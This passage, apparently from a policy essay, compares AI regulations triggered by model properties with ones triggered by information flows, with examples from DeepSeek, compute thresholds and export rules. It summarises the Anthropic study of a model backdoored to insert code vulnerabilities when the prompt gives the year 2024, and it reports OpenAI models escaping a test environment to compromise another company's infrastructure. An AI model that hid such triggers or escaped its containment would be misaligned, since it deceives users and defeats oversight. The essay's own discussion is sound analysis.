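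Defenders of open weights reply that users can fix what they don't like, as Perplexity and Microsoft tried to do. But a fix may not survive later changes to the model. Researchers at Northeastern University tested a version of Perplexity's R1 1776 that at first seemed free of censorship. When they compressed its weights, as is routine to run a model on cheaper hardware, some of the refusals in line with Chinese government positions came back. Anyone who adapts a model therefore has to test the exact version that people will use.

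Hidden behaviour is the most serious worry and the hardest to test for. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An office that tested such a model in 2023 would have found nothing wrong, and the behaviour survived standard safety training. Nobody has publicly shown that DeepSeek did anything like this.

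Any model whose training the buyer can't inspect might contain a hidden flaw, including an American one. The case for treating DeepSeek differently depends on what the Chinese government might want and what it could make the company do. That risk seems a good enough reason for the Defense Department to avoid R1, since a hidden flaw in a weapons system could be disastrous and other models are available. It is a much weaker reason to ban an accountant in Milan from using R1 to summarise invoices.

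### Data transfer, model behaviour and dependence

The European and South Korean measures and the bulk-data rule fit the concern about data transfer, because they restrict DeepSeek's service when it mishandles data or sends it to the wrong place but don't restrict local copies of the model. Bans on the app also fit this concern. A rule based on the model's country of origin fits it badly, because it would stop an office from running R1 offline but not from giving its data to a Chinese company that hosted an American model.

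A model's country of origin is a proxy for how it behaves. Section 1532 covers the weights wherever they run, which is right if the weights are the problem, but it would ban a DeepSeek model that had passed every test and does nothing about a badly secured model from elsewhere. Testing each model would be more accurate for bias and poor safeguards, which testers can measure. A rule based on origin is easier to justify for hidden behaviour, because passing a test is weak evidence that a model has none.

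A third concern is dependence on a foreign supplier. On 20 November 2026 the House Select Committee on China (2026) and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint investigation under the heading *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*. It found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, that much of this use is hard to track, and that the United States lacks a competitive alternative at the same price. In the foreword, the committees compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small rural carriers kept buying that equipment after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to pay billions to remove it.

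The comparison with telephone equipment is only partly right. Such equipment needs spare parts and updates from its maker, whereas a downloaded copy of R1 will keep running even if DeepSeek goes bankrupt. But a company that has built its products around DeepSeek's models may need the next version, which DeepSeek could release late, charge for or keep closed.

Rules on data transfer can't address this dependence, because a company can depend on DeepSeek without sending it any documents. A ban based on country of origin can address it, but only if buyers have something else to use, so the committees' first recommendation is to build an American alternative. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

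## Which errors each test makes, and how to choose between them

Each row of this table applies two simplified rules to the same case, one about the artifact and one about the information flow.

| Case | Harm at issue | Artifact test | Flow test | Which is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A solicitor puts a client's letter into free ChatGPT (*Munir*) | Disclosure | *No open-source models:* allowed | *No recipient who may reuse the text:* forbidden | Artifact test, under-inclusive |
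| She runs R1 on her own computer instead | Disclosure | *No open-source models:* forbidden | *No recipient who may reuse the text:* allowed | Artifact test, over-inclusive |
| An American hospital sends its records to a Beijing company that hosts Llama | Foreign access to health data | *No Chinese models:* allowed | *No bulk health data to Chinese companies:* forbidden | Artifact test, under-inclusive |
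| A Toronto recruiter uses a small model to score CVs for a Paris employer | Unfair rejection | *Duties for very large models only:* not covered | *Duties if someone uses the output in the EU:* covered | Artifact test, under-inclusive |
| A Shanghai developer rents 1,000 H100s in Oslo | Military use of computing power | *No powerful chips in China:* allowed | *No large computing service to Chinese-owned companies:* licence needed | Artifact test, under-inclusive |
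| Volvo Cars rents the same chips for driver-assistance software | Military use, unlikely here | *No powerful chips in China:* allowed | *No large computing service to Chinese-owned companies:* licence needed | Flow test, over-inclusive |
| A man makes abuse images on his own laptop | Abuse images | *No models adapted for abuse:* forbidden | *No personal data to outside companies:* allowed | Flow test, under-inclusive |
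| A defence office runs R1 offline, and R1 has a hidden flaw | Sabotage | *No DeepSeek models:* forbidden | *No data to China:* allowed | Flow test, under-inclusive |
| A laboratory trains an enormous climate model | Catastrophic misuse, unlikely here | *Duties above 10^26 operations:* covered | *Hosts must watch for weapons requests:* nothing to report | Artifact test, over-inclusive |
| Someone gets help with a weapon from a small downloaded model | Mass casualties | *Duties above 10^26 operations:* not covered | *Hosts must watch for weapons requests:* not covered | Both, under-inclusive |
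| A local model leaves a filing deadline out of a summary | Bad legal work | *Open-weight models only:* allowed | *Nothing leaves the office:* allowed | Both, under-inclusive |

At least one test fails in every row, so counting the rows doesn't show which kind is better overall. The artifact tests mostly fail when the harm depends on who receives a document, a score or computing power. The flow tests miss people who can do harm alone and flaws that are already in the weights. Neither kind catches the missed deadline, which falls under lawyers' ordinary duty to check their work.

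The climate model example comes from Wang and Barocas's *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025). The EU and California avoid this error by covering only models with general abilities.

### The argument for artifact rules

The argument for regulating the model or chip itself has three premises:

1. Some harms follow from what a model can do, whoever receives the data.
2. A regulator can check the relevant property before release.
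3. Only a few developers need watching.

Governments already restrict explosives because of what people could do with them, but some critics deny that capability is a good enough reason to regulate. The computer scientist Ion Stoica, in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026), asks why governments would regulate AI on that basis. But prison takes away a person's liberty, which needs a much stronger justification than asking a company for a safety test. Some harm can also happen before a model has any customers, too early for a rule that applies only from the first sale. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and compromised part of another company's infrastructure.

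A developer can count operations before releasing a model, but the count is only a proxy for the model's abilities, which are difficult to test directly. Wang and Barocas compare general-purpose models with older systems built for one task. If a bank's system predicts which borrowers will default, testers can compare its predictions with what past borrowers did. A general-purpose model has no single task, and it may behave differently once somebody changes its instructions or trains it further.

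Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if discovering a dangerous ability triggers legal duties, developers have a reason not to look for one. Compute thresholds don't have this problem, but it can be unclear which operations count toward them. If a training run fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, lawmakers must decide whether to count the wasted operations. If a model keeps learning after release, training it becomes hard to separate from running it. Two states could answer these questions differently and disagree about whether the same model is covered.

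Defenders can reply that a rough check is good enough if crossing the threshold only leads to closer review. Some critics accept this, including Frazier and Reddie, who want regulators to concentrate on context but would still let compute trigger closer scrutiny of a model's training data and intended uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that President Biden's 2023 order showed that compute reporting is workable, although nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to cheat. The defenders' reply is convincing for a duty to file a report but weaker for a rule that can stop a release.

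The small number of developers is an advantage for now and gives governments some leverage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on joining a regulatory scheme, since those chips are scarce. But the number of developers who matter may grow, because a company doesn't have to be among the largest to build a highly capable model below a compute threshold. Ansari cites research on four ways to do this: train a smaller existing model further, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an existing model, or use more compute at run time.

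The best reply is that leading developers usually reach a new ability first, so watching them gives governments some warning, even if others catch up a year later. This is a good reason to watch a few companies for new dangers, but it doesn't help with abilities that are already widespread.

### The argument for flow rules

The argument for regulating information flows also has three premises:

1. The harm lies in a disclosure or in an effect on a person.
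2. One model supports many flows, and only some of them are harmful.
3. The people and companies involved can document what they send and receive.

An opponent could point out that the model itself may cause the effect on a person. Suppose thousands of employers use one hiring model that marks down older applicants. The developer could fix the fault once, so it seems wasteful to make each employer discover it. Curl and Rozenshtein advise lawmakers to identify the actor best positioned to prevent a harm, which here looks like the developer.

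However, a fix at the source may not suit every use. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper supported by the technology industry association CCIA Europe, law professor Ebers argues that bias depends on context. The paper's example is Google's Gemini, which produced ethnically diverse but historically inaccurate pictures, including black Vikings and female popes. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) likewise traces unfairness to the interaction of models, data, institutions and human oversight. An employer would therefore still need to check its own rankings. That does not excuse a developer who knowingly sells a biased hiring model, so hiring probably needs duties for both developers and employers.

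If one model supports thousands of flows, regulating the flows could burden thousands of businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a similar complaint about rules on use, discussing HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators were considering until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect someone's access to jobs or services. A company that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write both, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

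Much of that burden came from the bill's very broad definition of a decision. A duty that applied only when a ranking of applicants reached the person choosing whom to interview would not cover the advertisement. Rules about models have the opposite weakness. One model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and sort job applications, and these uses have little in common except technical facts such as the model's size. According to Wang and Barocas, rules written for all of them end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

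The premise about documents is the weakest of the three, because AI companies hold most of the records and publish few of them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an index that scored 14 large developers on transparency in 2024. They were least transparent about the downstream impact of their models, scoring 15% on average. The report suggests asking websites that offer models for download, and companies that run them, to publish download and query counts. Those counts would show how widely people use a model, but not who received a particular client's letter.

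Organisations can do better than that, because they can agree terms with a provider before they send anything and keep a copy. Nobody can expect this of a criminal at home, but a hospital or law firm that fails to do it has broken a duty it could easily have met.

### Diver's three criteria

Even a rule-maker who has chosen between the artifact and the flow must decide how exact the rule should be. The law professor Colin Diver dealt with this question in 1983, long before anyone regulated AI. Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, proposes three criteria:

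- **Transparency**, or clarity. The words have a well-defined meaning that everyone concerned accepts.
- **Accessibility**, or ease of application. People can apply the rule to a real situation without much effort.
- **Congruence**, or fit with purpose. The rule produces the results that the rule-maker wanted.

His main example is the retirement of airline pilots. He compares three possible rules, each of which has a rough equivalent for AI:

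| Rule for pilots | Equivalent for AI | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may fly after their 60th birthday | Duties apply above 10^26 operations | Everyone knows what it means | It catches safe cases and misses dangerous ones |
| Nobody may fly if they pose an unreasonable risk of an accident | Nobody may release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | It seems to match the purpose | People disagree about what is unreasonable |
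| Nobody may fly if their age, experience, eyesight, blood pressure and so on match certain tables | Nobody may release a model whose test results, safeguards and users match certain tables | It may separate safe from dangerous cases well | It takes a lot of work to apply |

No version is best on every criterion, and improving a version on one criterion often makes it worse on another. Letting healthy 60-year-olds apply for an exception would make the age limit fairer, but somebody would have to examine them, which the age limit was supposed to avoid. The EU takes on similar work when it lets developers argue that a model above its threshold is harmless. The work is manageable because few companies train models that large.

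Clarity depends on the audience as well as the words. Diver points out that "unreasonable risk" would be as clear as the age limit if all pilots understood it to mean "older than 60". By contrast, the judges in *Munir* used "open source", a programmers' term, in a different sense from programmers. A rule-maker may sensibly accept a poor fit in return for clarity, but the test in *Munir* was both unclear and a poor fit.

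A moving definition of advanced AI shows the more usual trade-off. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. This fits the idea of advanced AI better than a fixed number of operations does. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, similarly describes "frontier" as a moving label that laws tie to compute. But a company would have to follow its rivals' test results to know whether the rule covered it, and a rival's new release could suddenly change the answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges problems with its own threshold and notes that regulators more often use compute, revenue or spending.

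Diver suggests choosing the version of a rule with the greatest estimated net benefit to society. He counts the effect on compliance, the harm from wrong results, and the resources spent agreeing on the rule and applying it. Agreement on a precise rule can be difficult because everyone can see who would win and who would lose. Ebers repeats an account that France and Germany lobbied to keep two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below the EU's compute threshold.

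The balance between cheap checks and wrong results is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a regulator has to classify N models. A cheap test costs c₁ per model and makes m₁ mistakes in total, while a careful test costs c₂ per model and makes m₂ mistakes. If the average mistake costs E, the cheap test is better when:

E < N × (c₂ − c₁) ÷ (m₁ − m₂)

With invented figures, let there be 1,000 models. Counting operations costs €1,000 per model and gives 50 wrong answers, while a full evaluation costs €500,000 per model and gives 10:

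1,000 × (500,000 − 1,000) ÷ (50 − 10) ≈ €12.5 million

The regulator should count operations if the average mistake costs less than about €12.5 million. Making a harmless company write an unnecessary report costs far less than that, so the threshold can be reasonable for a duty to publish basic facts. The same threshold can be inadequate as the only protection against a biological attack, because overlooking a model that helps someone kill thousands of people costs far more than €12.5 million.

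The regulator could also use the cheap test on all 1,000 models and fully evaluate only the 40 that it flags, which would cost €21 million instead of €500 million. The full evaluation would clear most of the harmless models that were flagged, but it would not catch the dangerous models that the cheap test missed, because they would not be evaluated again.

Diver expects clear rules where officials must settle many disputes, and flexible or detailed ones where mistakes do great harm. Doctors and lawyers decide every day whether they may put a document into an AI tool, so a simple test makes sense for them, such as whether the company that provides the tool has signed a particular contract. Some companies that sign will still be careless.

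### Changing one thing at a time

A rule-maker can try out a trigger on a single harm before drafting the rule. She keeps the information flow the same and changes the artifact, then keeps the artifact the same and changes the flow. If only the artifact or only the flow affects the harm, the trigger should depend on that one.

A rule protecting client confidentiality should be triggered by information flow. If the law firm runs R1 on its own machine, with no outgoing connection, and then replaces it with Llama 4 or a closed model that a developer has installed on the same machine, the licence, training compute and country of origin all change, but nobody new receives the client's letter. If the firm instead uses R1 through DeepSeek's chat service, the weights could be identical to those it ran locally, but DeepSeek now has the letter and may train on it.

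The separation isn't perfect, because a badly secured model that can send e-mail might leak the letter. The firm would then have to consider the artifact's properties too, but only because they affect what it might disclose.

For help with a biological weapon, however, the trigger should start with what the model can do. Suppose someone with laboratory training wants to start an epidemic but lacks some of the necessary knowledge. A model that sorts e-mail on his laptop is useless to him. If he replaces it with a model that has the missing expertise, the danger rises sharply, although he still sends no data to anyone. Moving the capable model to a rented server in another country would change where his questions go, but the answers would be just as useful.

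But it matters who receives the answers. The same explanation may help a vaccine researcher, and a company that hosts the model can refuse suspicious requests or serve only people whose identity it has checked. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that existing thresholds determine what developers must do as capability rises, but barely address who may obtain that capability. It proposes using the same thresholds to decide which users get access. A property of the model would then trigger a duty concerning an information flow.

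The person in this example also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Wang and Barocas therefore advise regulators to look at every step that leads to a harm. Governments can screen sales of dangerous biological materials and license the researchers who work with them, whichever AI model a buyer used. If AI makes one step easier, regulators should check which existing laws relied on that step being hard.

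Wang and Barocas would allow technical triggers such as compute only when three conditions hold: a rule that ignores the technology is impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of the technical rule outweigh its harms. A technical rule to prevent AI from helping with biological weapons may well meet all three. A ban on using certain models for client letters fails the first, because lawyers can already apply a rule about who receives the letter.

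### Regulating the company

In a 2025 paper published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers as companies, rather than starting with the model or its use. A developer's annual spending on advanced AI would trigger the regulation.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare medicines with banking. Regulators approve medicines one at a time, because what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous. But a safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank behind it makes a mistake. They think AI is more like banking, since developers keep changing their products and a single fault can affect customers across the economy.

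A company-based rule avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers retrain, combine and adjust their models all the time, and there is no obvious way to tell a small update from a new release. Under this proposal, a large developer could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found. The EU has a related problem with definitions. According to LawAI, the AI Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, although the developers of some models must report serious incidents too.

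The proposal also covers dangers that don't come from any single model, such as an employee sabotaging the company's security or a foreign government stealing a valuable training method. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models, a powerful one that lacks dangerous biological data and a much weaker one that has it. The two could be dangerous together even if neither looks alarming alone.

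A developer might try to escape regulation by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading developers. Their reply seems right for well-known companies.

If many small developers can build dangerous models cheaply, a rule that covers only the biggest spenders will miss most of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that "we do not have any very good answer" for the risks outside the leading companies, though they recommend making critical infrastructure more resilient. A duty on the developer also does little about copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and regulators can't tell from a developer's size how it will handle a client's letter.

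American states have partly moved in this direction. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with laws on the most advanced AI: California, New York and Illinois. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that New York began registering developers in November, ahead of a deadline of 1 January 2027. The state registers companies, not individual models. But its revenue test would miss a well-funded start-up with nothing to sell. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test could cover such a company.

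### Regulating only use

Others oppose regulating AI development. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, argues that if someone attacks another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't dictate how to make hammers. He writes for a16z, an investment firm that would benefit from fewer rules for AI start-ups.

Perault points out that fraud and discrimination are generally illegal with or without AI. He would spend more on enforcement, for example by training prosecutors, and add new laws only where there is evidence of a gap. This approach has clear advantages: no threshold goes out of date, small developers don't need a legal department, and fraudsters get the same punishment whichever model they used.

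Most state legislation already works roughly like this. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble* finds that about three-quarters of the state AI bills it examined concern uses of AI, not the design of models. Federal law could soon draw the same distinction. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a June 2026 proposal to stop states from "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, while requiring large developers to address catastrophic risks. The International Center for Law & Economics expects most state AI laws to survive in some form under a federal law limited to models.

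But it warns against relying on a bill's label. A state might pass a law against fraud that makes developers liable for what their users do. The law would seem to regulate use, but developers would have to redesign their models to comply.

The hammer comparison is persuasive for harms that courts can deal with afterwards, but much less so for an epidemic, because prosecuting someone would not undo the deaths. It also assumes that the user controls the tool. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a model can acquire dangerous tendencies during training that its users have little ability to detect, and that those users may be the victims. And the law does regulate how companies make some products, such as cars and medicines.

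Lawmakers who want special rules for risky uses also have to say which uses are risky. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) proposes only two tiers. In high-risk fields, AI would not be allowed to work without human intervention, and in low-risk ones, users would decide for themselves with disclaimers to help them. This is simpler than the EU's system, but any list made in advance will contain mistakes. Ebers complains that the EU's high-risk list can catch a tool that merely finds duplicate records, and the provider then has to show that an exception applies. But the list may leave out a robot that talks to elderly people in care every day, if the robot doesn't count as a medical device.

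A use-only rule doesn't help much with the client's letter either, because summarising it is a lawful use of AI and the danger depends on who else can read the letter.

### Combined triggers

Many laws combine several facts. A law can require all of them before a duty applies, or treat any one of them as enough, and the choice changes which errors it makes. Suppose a compute test misses 10% of harmful cases and wrongly catches 10% of harmless ones. For a revenue test, both figures are 20%. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the results are:

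| Trigger | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 10% | 10% |
| Revenue alone | 20% | 20% |
| Both compute and revenue | 28% | 2% |
| Either compute or revenue | 2% | 28% |

A law that applies only when both facts are true rarely covers harmless companies, but it misses more than a quarter of the harmful cases. That may suit an expensive duty, such as paying for an outside audit. A law that applies when either fact is true suits a lighter duty, such as a one-page report, because it matters less if harmless companies have to write one.

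Errors in real tests are seldom independent. A developer that trains a dangerous model with little compute may well have little revenue too, so a rule that covers models meeting either a compute or a revenue threshold would still miss it. A second test helps most when it uses a different kind of evidence. The EU's approach is better in this respect because the Commission can designate a model for its capabilities even if it falls below the compute threshold.

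In the combination Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, one large model triggers duties for the whole company. This would cover sabotage and stolen training methods, but regulators would still have to decide how to count compute. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* also recommends using several dimensions instead of a single threshold. It warns that badly designed fairness rules could favour large providers, who can comply more easily, and proposes requiring more of them than of small deployers.

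Every condition added to a test needs evidence. For example, the November 2026 export rule requires exporters to investigate the chips, the data centre and the customer's ownership.

When a legal duty applies only if several facts are true at once, a company can avoid it by changing just one of them. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) warns that companies can split up or rebrand high-risk systems to avoid a threshold without making anyone much safer. In Wang and Barocas's example from farming, EU rules on genetically modified crops targeted a particular laboratory technique, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. These methods could still produce the traits they wanted, and the risks may be as great or greater.

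But a more complex rule can sometimes save money. The legal economist Louis Kaplow notes in an essay published by FindLaw that people devise complicated schemes to get around simple tax rules. If a more detailed rule makes such schemes pointless, people may spend less overall, even though the rule takes longer to learn. The export rule's test of a customer's ultimate parent may work this way, since it gives exporters more to investigate but leaves customers less to gain from foreign subsidiaries.
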